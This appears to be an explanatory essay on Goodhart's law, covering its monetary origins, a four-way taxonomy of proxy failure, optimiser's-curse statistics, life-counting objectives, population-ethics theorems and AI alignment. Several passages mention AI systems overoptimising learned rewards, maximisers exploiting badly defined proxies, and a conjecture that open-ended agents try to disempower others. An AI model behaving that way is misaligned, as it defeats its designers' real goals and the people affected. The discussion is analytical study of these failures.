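# Goodhart's law and objectives that maximise a count or a total

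## Proxies, totals and the four ways a measure fails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure of something people want tends to stop tracking it once they optimise the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. People have since found the same pattern in schools, companies and machine learning. It often occurs when the objective is a total, such as the number of animals, clicks, points or passed tests. A total is easy to compute, and it is clear whether a higher or lower number is better, but it usually stands in for something harder to measure.

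The *target* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that someone optimises instead. A school whose target is learning may use test scores as its proxy. How far the proxy diverges from the target depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a process selects for high values of the proxy. Picking the best of a thousand candidates applies more pressure than picking the better of two, and a long training run applies more than a short one.

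Many proxies are *aggregate objectives*, functions whose value is a count, a sum or an average over many units. A unit is whatever adds one to the count, such as an organism, a click or a passed test. Suppose there are N units, and unit i has a score wᵢ, for instance an animal's health on a ten-point scale. Then:

- count = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = N
- sum = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N
- average = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

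The same change can move a count, a sum and an average in different directions. Take a herd of 100 animals with an average health of 6, and so a sum of 600. Adding one animal with a health of 2 raises the count to 101 and the sum to 602, but lowers the average to about 5.96. Culling ten animals with a health of 2 from the original herd cuts the count to 90 and the sum to 580, but raises the average to about 6.4. Someone maximising the count can ignore the animals' health. Someone maximising the sum will add any animal that scores above zero, and someone maximising the average can gain by culling animals with below-average health.

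In machine learning, a *reward* is a number that a learning system receives for what it does. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of training methods that make behaviour more frequent when it leads to more reward. The objective is usually the total reward over many steps, so it too is an aggregate objective.

### A remark about money

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could influence it only indirectly. Many therefore set targets for a monetary aggregate, a total of cash and certain bank deposits, which they thought they might be able to manage. Each country tended to pick the aggregate whose past relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would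 have weakened them anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever aggregate the authorities had chosen.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway joke, based on a limited set of observations. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a more theoretical argument that a change of policy changes the behaviour of the people under it. In banking, the law works partly because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, according to a reference book quoted by McIntyre (2000). A bank can then move business out of the category that the authorities are watching. Goodhart thinks his law is somewhat broader than Lucas's point, because the authorities have incentives too.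 After announcing a target, they may adjust their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate, to claim a success.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is later and much more general. It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities that follows an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin. Her "target" is the number people have to reach, which is the proxy rather than what the designer wants. The wording also omits Goodhart's setting, in which a regulator tries to control a system whose members can respond. This omission made the law easy to apply in other fields, but it also let people use one name for several different failures.

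### One reserve, four failures

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed that at least four mechanisms can make a proxy fail when it is optimised. MIRI's *New paper* summarises them, using V for the true goal and U for the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives each mechanism a simple model and divides some of them further. It starts with a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and who accepts only states of the world in which the metric passes a threshold.

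A government that owns several wildlife reserves might pay each manager by the number of animals alive at the yearly census. The target is a large, healthy population that will still be there in twenty years, and the census count is the proxy for it.

The census is noisy because counters miss animals in the undergrowth and count others twice. If the government picks the reserve with the highest count, that reserve probably has many animals, but it probably also benefited from counting errors. This is *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the target. It happens even if nobody cheats and the reserve doesn't change. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as the simplest of the effects and the one nobody can avoid, since every inexact measure has some error that selection can favour.

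*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when pushing a proxy very high creates conditions unlike those in which people saw the proxy and the target move together. At ordinary densities, for example, a bigger herd is a good sign. But if a manager keeps adding animals far beyond those densities, they strip the vegetation, the soil washes away and disease spreads, so the highest count precedes a collapse.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, the observer fits too simple a model. Suppose the true benefit of a herd of N animals is N − N²/1,000. At 50 animals the benefit is 47.5 and at 100 it is 90, so a straight line fits the early records well enough. But the benefit peaks at 500 animals and falls back to zero at 1,000, where the straight line would predict a large benefit. The squared term applied at every herd size but was too small to notice in the early records.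 In the second, the relationship itself changes at some boundary. Their example is wind speed, which varies with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer. The reserve has such a boundary where the herd begins to eat plants faster than they regrow.

A different manager notices that more animals gather at the census site in good years, and so puts out feed there. The count goes up but the population doesn't, because the feed only draws in animals that already live elsewhere in the reserve. This is *causal* Goodhart, in which someone acts on the measure, or on something that affects it, in a way that bypasses the target. Manheim and Garrabrant call the manager's version intervening on an intermediary, because crowding at the site links the population to the count. Writing a higher figure in the ledger would be metric manipulation, the crudest form of causal Goodhart.

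They also describe intervention on a shared cause, which is less obviously a mistake. If a teacher drills general test-taking skill, scores on two tests may both rise while a pupil's score on one becomes a poorer guide to their score on the other. The outcome is not necessarily worse than before, but pushing the same metric further achieves less. Causal failures can also happen without ignorance, since a planner who understands wind perfectly still changes it by building enough windmills.

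Finally, suppose the managers pay contractors for each extra animal at the census, and the contractors truck animals in from outside the reserve and truck them out again afterwards. This is *adversarial* Goodhart, in which another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant give two main forms. In the first, an agent knows which metric the regulator will use and arranges matters so that selection on it serves the agent's own ends. They connect this with Campbell's law, which holds that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it. In the second, the regulator creates the incentive, as in the story of the cobra effect, where British authorities in India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The trucking is an example of the second form. No animals were trucked in during the years when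 the government learned that counts follow populations, and nobody thought of trucking as a variable until people could make money from it.

Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on whose objective is being considered. A manager who believes that the feed enlarges the herd has made a causal error. If the manager knows that it doesn't and wants the bonus, the government is facing an adversary, even though the feed, the animals and the count are the same. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly count a teacher altering grades as a causal case only if the teacher is the regulator.

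### What noise costs

The regressional case is the one that simple algebra can settle. Let V be the number of animals really present in a reserve, measured from the average across reserves, and let the count be U = V + X, where X is the census error. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero. The expected value of V given the count is then a straight line through the origin, with slope cov(V, U)/var(U). Because the error is independent of the population, cov(V, U) is just var(V), and var(U) is var(V) + var(X). Hence:

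E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

If both standard deviations are 10, the fraction is 100/200, or one half, so a reserve with a count 40 above average should be expected to hold 20 more animals than average. Under these assumptions, a real excess of 20 with a counting error of 20 is about 55 times as likely as a real excess of 40 with no error, because two moderately unusual events are more likely together than one very unusual event. A more careful census, with an error standard deviation of 5, would raise the expected excess to 32, while a less careful one, with an error standard deviation of 20, would lower it to 8.

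The count exaggerates differences between reserves, but the slope is positive, so a higher count still means a higher expected true value. A reserve 40 above average on the count is expected to be 20 above in true value, compared with 15 for a reserve 30 above on the count. With no other information, the government should pick the reserve with the highest count. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same formula for training language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They interpret it as dividing optimisation effort between the target and the noise in proportion to their variances. They point out that if this were the only kind of error, the true value would always rise with the proxy. That conclusion depends on the shape of the noise, and it can fail if the noise includes rare but enormous errors.

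Decision analysts have described the same effect. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. If the options are all equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, according to pages from the paper reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019).

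Ben-Haim gives a short proof that also covers options with unequal true values. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate is therefore at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. It follows that the winner's estimate minus its true value is at least the best option's estimate minus its true value. If the estimates are unbiased, the second difference averages zero, so the first averages zero or more. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. It also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated, because an error common to every option does not help any one of them win.

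The figure for ten options also applies to the reserves. With standard deviations of 10 for both populations and errors, the counts have a standard deviation of about 14.1. The highest of ten counts will then be about 21.8 above average, but the reserve that produced it will hold only about 10.9 more animals than average. Anyone who budgets on that count will overestimate the reserve's population by about 10.9 animals. The reserve with the most animals would hold about 15.4 more than average, so choosing by a noisy count instead of a perfect one gives a reserve with only about 4.5 fewer animals.

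Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst combines a prior belief about the true values with the estimates, giving noisier estimates less weight, and ranks the options by the result. The reserve formula does this by pulling every count towards the average. If all the counts are equally noisy, this lowers the highest estimates without changing the ranking, but if some are noisier than others, the ranking can change too. Suppose a ground survey with an error of 5 puts one reserve 30 above average, while an aerial survey with an error of 20 puts another 60 above. The corrected figures are 24 and 12, so the first reserve is the better choice even though its apparent excess is half as large.

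*Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a harsher example. Five actions are each worth 10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are each worth −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Anyone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because high-variance estimates are more likely to be far too high.

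The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law. A powerful agent that neutrally optimises a proxy will tend, without any ill will, to find places where the proxy exceeds the target, including places where the designer defined the proxy badly. This happens because very high proxy values occur disproportionately where the proxy is too high. A wider search covers more such places. According to Arbital, the Bayesian remedy has the same problem, because it assumes that the prior and the variance estimates are correct, and a wide search will find mistakes in those too. Ben-Haim also questions where the remedy's probability distributions would come from.

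It is less clear how often Goodhart's curse does real damage. The Arbital article cites Garrabrant's observation that when two normal variables are positively correlated, choosing the highest proxy is still the best strategy and probably gives a very good result. It also describes an AI that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but the greatest possible number of smiles might consist of microscopic smiley faces with no happiness anywhere. When the article appeared, nobody had convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse. Random noise in the proxy explains the mild cases, while the smiley faces are closer to the extremal variant than to a count that is high by chance.

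### Does the taxonomy hold up?

That difference in severity has led some readers to ask whether the regressional variant belongs on the list. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* discusses Garrabrant's example that height is correlated with basketball ability but the tallest person is not the best player. It argues that if this only means that an imperfect measure gives imperfect results, the point is obvious and does not fit the law. Height was a decent but imperfect guide before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall. The post suggests reserving the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable.

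The history of the law supports this objection. Goodhart was talking about people and institutions that respond to control. He kept to that reading in a later paper, *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models people who alter, at some cost, the data that a prediction algorithm will use on them. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed.

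The objection is statistically weaker than it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and this collapse does occur when the variables are normally distributed. The correlation between count and population is about 0.71 across all the reserves in the example, but about 0.27 among those with counts more than 40 above average. The counts in this group are mostly just above the cutoff, while the uncertainty about the true populations is nearly as wide as before, so the order within the group is mostly luck. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* mentions the decline in a parenthesis and sets it aside.

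In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider a normally distributed goal and a normally distributed error, with the goal varying more than the error. As the threshold on the proxy rises, the correlation between proxy and goal above that threshold falls to zero, while the expected goal keeps growing without bound. They call this benign Goodhart, and reserve "strong" for cases where optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Regressional error therefore counts as Goodhart's law if it is enough that the proxy stops being a good measure at the top of its range, but not if using the proxy must also leave someone worse off.

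The complaint that "adversarial" is too broad seems to me the sounder one.

The regressional, extremal and causal categories describe how a proxy diverges from its target, while the adversarial category describes who causes the divergence. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the adversary can work through any of the other three. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* accepts this mixture of statistical and agent-based definitions as probably the best available, but wants finer divisions. One would separate incentives that most reward the wrong outcome from incentives that are wrong only locally. For example, a tax of 10% on incomes up to some limit, and 15% on the whole of any income above it, gives people just below the limit a reason not to earn slightly more, even if the system is otherwise sensible. Another possible division covers agents who corrupt the information that reaches the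 person in charge, like executives who inflate earnings reports to collect bonuses.

Manheim replied to the post that the paper had already described the adversarial category as less clear than the others. He later argued that every failure involving several agents is fundamentally a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also suggests that "adversarial" is not really a fourth mechanism. Researchers still use the terms loosely. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents who report under a scoring rule, derives a formula for how their behaviour shifts and calls it an instance of causal Goodhart, though Manheim and Garrabrant would arguably have called it adversarial. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes a new classification of the causes.

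The four labels still help diagnose why a measure fails. Gao and colleagues optimised language models against a learned proxy for a "gold" score and saw the gold score rise and then fall. Normally distributed, independent noise cannot produce a fall, so they could rule out that form of regressional error as the whole explanation, and they attributed most of the decline to extremal error.

The four kinds of failure also need different repairs. Ten repeat censuses would shrink the regressional error in the reserve's count, but they would still include the trucked-in animals, because those animals are on the reserve during the count. Tagging the resident animals would expose the trucking, but it would not stop a manager from overstocking with animals born on the reserve. To prevent that, the government would have to cap the herd near densities it has already seen the land support, or pay for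 the state of the vegetation as well. Feed at the census site would no longer raise the count if the counters chose their sites at random and kept them secret until the day.

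## An objective that counts living things

*Maximizing life universally*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, extends the idea of a wildlife census from one piece of land to the whole universe. The post questions pain and pleasure as moral standards because drugs can manipulate them and because they could justify killing sick people against their will. It suggests that life is a better basis, provided that physics and information theory can define it objectively. The suggested policies include minimising killing, having lots of children, using solar energy in deserts, building computers and colonising space. The last is to create a superintelligence, even if that means the end of humanity.

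Most of the replies were critical. One commenter compared the author to a paperclip maximiser, AI safety's stock example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips because its objective counts only paperclips. Another predicted that a life-maximiser would fill the universe with something simple that qualifies as life, probably bacteria, of one kind or many depending on how the goal was worded. A third asked whether a universe full of life would be a success if nothing in it could think or care about anything.

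The author replied that the aim was to maximise the use of free energy, meaning energy that can do work, not the number of lives. The post had already suggested counting the computation that free energy drives before it dissipates, or the number of orderly events. The bacteria objection therefore applies more to the post's title than to its contents. But counting lives does have the problem the objection describes, and changing the unit doesn't fix it.

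### The cheapest thing that qualifies

Suppose a maximiser has 1,000 units of energy a day and can keep three kinds of organism alive. A human needs 100 units, a worm needs 1 and a microbe needs 0.001. These figures are invented, but only their order matters. The maximiser can support 10 humans, 1,000 worms or 1,000,000 microbes. Mixing them doesn't help, because one human uses as much energy as 100,000 microbes, so keeping a single human lowers the count to 900,001. If E is the energy available and c is the upkeep of one organism, the count is

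N = E / c

The maximiser cannot change E, and c is the only property of the organism in the formula, so the count is highest when c is as low as the definition of life allows.

This is extremal Goodhart. On Earth today, a place with more living things is often better in other ways too, as a forest is better than a car park. People learned that from ecosystems that evolved, and a universe of microbes is far outside the range of those ecosystems. When a reserve is overstocked, the herd eventually collapses, and the falling count is a warning. But the number of microbes could stay at a million indefinitely, and nobody looking only at the count would see a problem.

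An obvious response is to tighten the definition. The table shows what the same 1,000 units would then buy, again with invented figures.

| What counts as a life | Cheapest thing that qualifies | Upkeep | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything alive | Microbe | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| Anything with a nervous system | Worm | 1 | 1,000 |
| Any living human | Human in a permanent coma | 50 | 20 |
| Any conscious human | Human awake in a small cell | 80 | 12 |

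Each new requirement moves the optimum, and the result in the last row is far less alien than the one in the first. But the maximiser still picks the lowest-energy case that the definition allows, so it saves energy on every feature that the target depends on but the proxy leaves out. Company, daylight and exercise all use energy that could keep someone else alive. A designer could keep adding requirements until only good lives qualified, but that would mean writing down everything that makes a life good, which counting was supposed to avoid.

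The free-energy version has the same structure. If the objective is the number of computational steps, the best machine is the one that uses the least energy per step, even if all it does is add one to a number for ever.

Another forum post, *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"*, proposes variety instead. Its author fears that people will end up building some kind of maximiser, and argues that the least harmful thing for it to maximise is the diversity of the universe's states over the universe's whole history. This objective would rule out a uniform mass of bacteria and give the maximiser a reason to protect ecosystems, which keep producing new states.

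Something can be varied without being valuable. The author gives 0123456789 as an example of a sequence with more diversity than 1010101010. Those ten digits can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all equally varied, and hardly any would interest anyone. The author also adds further layers, including the empowerment of others and local well-being, but the more fundamental layers take priority, so diversity prevails when it conflicts with people's interests.

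### Free births in Polyworld

Nobody has built a universal life-maximiser, but artificial-life researchers have watched simulated populations compete to leave descendants. One case has become a standard story about badly specified objectives. In the usual retelling, giving birth required no energy, so a population evolved that lived by eating its young.

Larry Yaeger wrote the simulation, Polyworld, at Apple Computer in the early 1990s. Its organisms live on a plane, see it through simulated vision and act through small neural networks. They can eat, mate, fight and move, and nearly everything they do uses energy. Dead organisms become food. Once a population can sustain itself by mating, Polyworld applies no fitness function except survival. Yaeger wanted to see complex behaviour emerge, but selection favoured the organisms that left the most copies of their genes.

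Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a recurring species, the "indolent cannibals". They never went far from their parents or offspring. They mated with each other, fought, killed each other and ate the dead. They were most common in early versions, before Yaeger required parents to give some of their energy to their young. *Polyworld Movies*, his annotated collection of recordings, adds that every newborn came with a good supply of energy, which made children "an excellent energy source".

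The life-maximiser had to divide a fixed supply of energy among its organisms, but in early Polyworld each new organism brought energy with it. If a newborn arrives with 50 units and its parents lose none, every birth adds 50 units to the colony's total, so upkeep no longer limits the count in the same way.

Contrary to the popular story, Yaeger found that the colonies did not need to eat their young. When he removed the food that organisms normally left when they died, the same kind of species still emerged. He concluded that the main benefit of staying put was a ready supply of mates. In *PolyWorld*, a talk on the project, Yaeger (1993) called "cannibal" somewhat of a misnomer. His test doesn't show that births requiring no energy were harmless, since easy reproduction also rewards an organism for living next to potential mates.

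Yaeger fixed this by making parents give up a share of their energy, which their genes determined. He didn't have to forbid cannibalism or define laziness. The behaviour then occurred only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where organisms with poor motor skills tended to collect. According to *Polyworld Movies*, clusters and moving swarms still appeared, but the static colonies never came back.

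A later experiment used something closer to a deliberately chosen proxy. In some Polyworld runs, the complexity of the organisms' neural activity rose as they evolved to exploit patches of food. Yaeger then used complexity itself as the fitness function in a small number of runs. Complexity grew to roughly three times the highest level in the earlier runs, but the organisms never paid much attention to food. The comparison isn't clean, because the new world had moving food and growing barriers that divided it, and natural selection had not done well there either. Still, selecting for complexity did not produce the useful behaviour that had accompanied it when nobody selected for it.

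### Weighting lives by welfare

An objective that counts lives gives a microbe as much weight as a person. The natural fix is to score each life by how good it is for the one living it. A life worth living scores above zero, a life worse than nothing scores below zero, and a neutral life scores zero. Ranking populations by the sum of these scores is called the *total view*, which total utilitarians accept. If microbes have no welfare, a million of them add nothing to the total.

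The maximiser will then choose the organism with the most welfare per unit of energy. Suppose a human has an upkeep of 100 and a welfare of 60, while a worm has an upkeep of 1 and a welfare of 0.9. The energy that supports ten humans, with a total welfare of 600, could instead support a thousand worms, with a total of 900, so the maximiser chooses worms. If a worm's welfare is only 0.5, the worms' total is 500 and the maximiser chooses humans. This is an improvement on the plain count, under which it always chooses the organism with the lower upkeep.

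The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the best-known objection to the total view in 1984 and named it the *Repugnant Conclusion*. The objection doesn't depend on energy. Ryberg (2019), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, quotes Parfit's original version, which starts with at least ten billion people who all live very well. On the total view, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even if each life in it were barely worth living. For example, a million people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 100 million, so 101 million people with a welfare of 1 each would be better. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, adapts Parfit to suggest that such lives might involve working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

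The universe of microbes is a clear case of Goodhart's law. The count rose while welfare fell, so total utilitarians would agree that it is a failure. The potato-eaters of the Repugnant Conclusion are not a clear case, because the total measures their welfare perfectly and the dispute is over whether anyone should want to maximise it. Better measurement can fix a bad proxy for welfare, but it cannot settle whether total welfare is the right target.

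### Averages and mixtures

The *average view* ranks populations by welfare per life. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because a million people at welfare 100 have a higher average than any number of people at welfare 1. It also treats one person at 100 as just as good as a billion people at 100.

On the average view, it can also be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, even though the original people are unaffected either way. Arrhenius calls this the *Sadistic Conclusion*. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 50. Adding ten more people at 5, whose lives are worth living, lowers the average to 27.5. Adding one person at −50, whose life is much worse than nothing, lowers it only to about 40.9, so creating the miserable person counts as the better choice.

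Parfit found an equally odd result in a world where most people's lives are terrible. If a hundred people have a welfare of −80, adding a hundred children whose welfare will be −70 raises the average to −75, so on the average view it is better to have them.

The total view goes wrong with huge populations and the average view with small additions. A weighted sum of the two still goes wrong with huge populations, because the total can grow without limit as people are added, while the average cannot rise above the welfare of the best possible life. Suppose a designer scores each population by its total welfare plus 1,000 times its average. A thousand people at 100 then score 200,000, half from the total and half from the average. A million people at 1 score about five times as much, 1,001,000, of which only 1,000 comes from the average.

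A larger weight on the average only raises the population size at which this happens. If the designer multiplies the average by a million, the original thousand people score 100.1 million, and slightly more than 99.1 million people at 1 would beat them. Neither weight avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. With a weight of 1,000, adding one person at −50 to the original thousand gives a score of about 199,800, while adding a hundred people at 5 gives only about 191,900. With a weight of a million, the scores are about 99.95 million and 91.5 million. The same formula therefore leads to both conclusions, at different population sizes.

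Philosophers have tried subtler compromises, such as Yew-Kwang Ng's, which multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that grows more and more slowly. In Arrhenius's example, the first person adds 1 to this multiplier, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on. If the population starts as one person with a welfare of 100, adding two people at +1 gives 2.71 × 34, or about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94. Ng's theory therefore ranks adding the one unhappy life above adding the two happy ones.

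Theodore Sider's version sorts people with positive welfare from best to worst and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. Under this theory, adding a life worth living never makes things worse, but people near the bottom are treated unfairly. If each weight is half the previous one, two people at 10 score 10 + 5 = 15. One person at 16 and another at 2 score higher, at 16 + 1 = 17, despite having less total welfare and far more inequality. Results like this are why Sider did not endorse the theory.

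Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson instead subtract a fixed amount, the *critical level*, from each person's welfare before adding up the results. With a critical level of 5, a vast population with a welfare of 1 each has a large negative score, so the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows. But adding a hundred people at 4 lowers the score by 100, which is more than the 55 lost by adding one person at −50.

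*Revisiting variable value population principles* covers a broad class of theories in which the value of additional lives varies. It proves that, under a relatively mild condition on their behaviour in the limit, any of these theories that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

### Four comparisons in a circle

Arrhenius went further and looked for conflicts between principles, whatever the formula. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a proof of one of the simplest results that takes only three short steps. With figures adapted from Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, it concerns four populations:

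- A: one million people at 100
- A+: the same million people at 101, plus 99 million more at 1
- E: 100 million people at 2
- Z: 100 million people at 3

Four plausible principles then rank them as follows.

1. A+ is at least as good as A. Everyone in A is better off, and the newcomers have lives worth living. (Dominance Addition)
2. E is at least as good as A+. If enough people are badly off, it is no loss to bring everyone to the same level, slightly above theirs. Here the total is 200 million in both cases. (Inequality Aversion)
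3. Z is better than E. The populations are the same size, both are perfectly equal, and everyone in Z is better off. (Egalitarian Dominance)
4. A is at least as good as Z. Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. (Quality)

Following the circle from A to Z and back implies that A is better than itself. The exact numbers don't matter. If 99 million people are too few for the second step, a larger number will work.

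Anyone who ranks populations must therefore give up at least one principle. The total view violates Quality, and the average view violates Dominance Addition because A+ has an average of only 2. Someone could reject Inequality Aversion by holding that no number of small gains to the badly off can make up for the loss of excellent lives. But Thomas points out that a series of small steps, each worth no more than a gram of chocolate, connects excellent lives to poor ones, which makes it hard to say where the cutoff between them would be.

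The theorem is about which populations are better, but it also applies to any machine that maximises a score. A score gives every population a number, and ranking by number cannot produce a cycle (A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A), so the machine's ranking must break at least one of the four principles in some cases. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, describe the Repugnant Conclusion as a problem not just for utilitarianism but for any moral theory that gives some weight to welfare.

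### The case for accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers would give up Quality and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer argues that the steps leading to it are more convincing than the feeling that it must be wrong. Everyone who would exist in A or A+ has a self-interested reason to prefer A+, since the original people are better off and the newcomers would rather live than not. Moving from A+ to Z raises the total and the average and makes everyone equal, and hardly anyone thinks equality is bad in itself. Huemer also defends the assumption that "better than" is transitive. Someone who prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P would pay for each swap and end up with the option they started with and less money.

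He thinks biases can explain the opposing intuition. People comparing A with Z tend to imagine living in each, and naturally choose A. This comparison leaves out the 99 million people who would not exist in A, so it cannot settle whether their number matters. People are also bad at imagining large numbers, so a million and a billion feel much the same to them.

This is a serious argument, particularly since the proposed alternatives have strange consequences. But accepting the Repugnant Conclusion on the total view also means accepting the harsher *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, in which the population ranked as better includes people whose lives are terrible. For example, a million people at −100 and 300 million people at 1 have a total of 200 million, so the total view ranks them above a million people at 100, whose total is 100 million.

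Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, offers a theorem that doesn't assume that a good theory must avoid the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion. Thomas found a mistake in the proof but proved a slightly weaker result that he considers almost as repugnant. A total utilitarian can accept that result too, though it is harder to accept than the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion.

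Simon Knutsson rejects the search for such trade-offs. Most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that making happy people happier can compensate for someone else's suffering, and Knutsson thinks that exchange would be immoral. He thinks none of the theorems is a problem for views like his. However, his objection doesn't directly apply to the four-step version, because nobody in it has a life worse than nothing.

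### Leaving some comparisons open

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley uses these results to propose that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as autonomous weapons or software that allocates medical care, should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. Given how much people disagree, he thinks it would be irresponsible to build in any one of the unwelcome conclusions. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because supervisors who choose between pairs of outcomes will apply the same conflicting principles.

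One option is a *partial ordering*, which lets the system treat two outcomes as incomparable rather than equally good. It is meant for cases where people are torn between aims they cannot trade off. Eckersley proves that the system must leave at least two comparisons in the circle open, for instance E against A+ and A against Z. If it leaves only one open, the other three settle it. For example, if A+ is at least as good as A, E is at least as good as A+, and Z is better than E, then Z is better than A.

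The other option is to give each comparison a probability. The correct ranking must break at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle with n steps, that minimum becomes 1/n. A system could therefore be 75% confident in each of the four comparisons, but not 90%.

The difficulty comes when the system has to act but cannot rank its options. Eckersley lists several things it could do: nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing also has consequences, and a human supervisor may be just as unsure.

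Treating incomparable options as equally good can even lead the system to a worse outcome through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose it leaves open how E compares with A+ and how A compares with Z. To be consistent, it must then also leave open how A compares with E. It could move from Z to A, and then from A to E, without choosing an option it ranks as worse. But E is the same population as Z with everyone worse off. The system would have to remember its earlier choices to avoid this, and Eckersley suggests record keeping for a related kind of learned objective.

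Probabilities make it easier to act. The system could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads the next by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Any such rule will still sometimes break one of the principles, if only by doing nothing. But Eckersley argues that choosing randomly among well-supported options would at least avoid sacrificing the same aim every time. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with open-ended objectives and no uncertainty about them will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will mostly leave others alone.

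How often the system would get stuck depends on the choices it faces. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* raises the possibility that all the rival theories recommend the same climate policy once the facts are known. In that case, a partial ordering would be enough to choose a policy. A maximiser that could create any population would get stuck more often, because it would face choices like A against Z directly.

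### When values are slightly wrong

Eckersley's probabilities can represent uncertainty about which ranking is correct, but there may be no correct ranking. Some people working on AI alignment argue that humans have no single true utility function for a machine to approximate. Working out what someone values requires deciding what counts as part of the person and what to do when they say different things at different times, and reasonable people could decide differently and reach different answers. This complicates the usual statement of Goodhart's law, which compares a proxy with one definite target.

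A weaker form of Goodhart's law can still hold, in which a model of someone's values becomes less reliable outside the situations where people have checked it. A universe of microbes would still be a disaster, because it is bad on almost any reasonable account of what people value. Population Z is bad on some accounts and good on others, so there may be no fact about whether a machine that created it had missed its target.

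A stronger claim is that nearly any mistake about values will be disastrous if a machine optimises hard enough. Yudkowsky, who coined "Goodhart's curse", argues that value is *fragile*, meaning that losing a single dimension of it can leave a future worth nothing. A future without boredom might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever. A future with no concern for reality might put everyone in machines that simulate a good life, and one with no concern for consciousness might flourish with nobody to experience it.

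Joe Carlsmith examines this claim in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". The closest thing he has found to a formal argument for it is extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary outcomes, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space. If the agreement breaks down there, the fact that the slightly wrong values rank an outcome highest is no evidence of how good it is, so in expectation it is no better than a random arrangement of matter, which is probably worthless.

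Carlsmith doesn't regard this as conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways of being slightly different.

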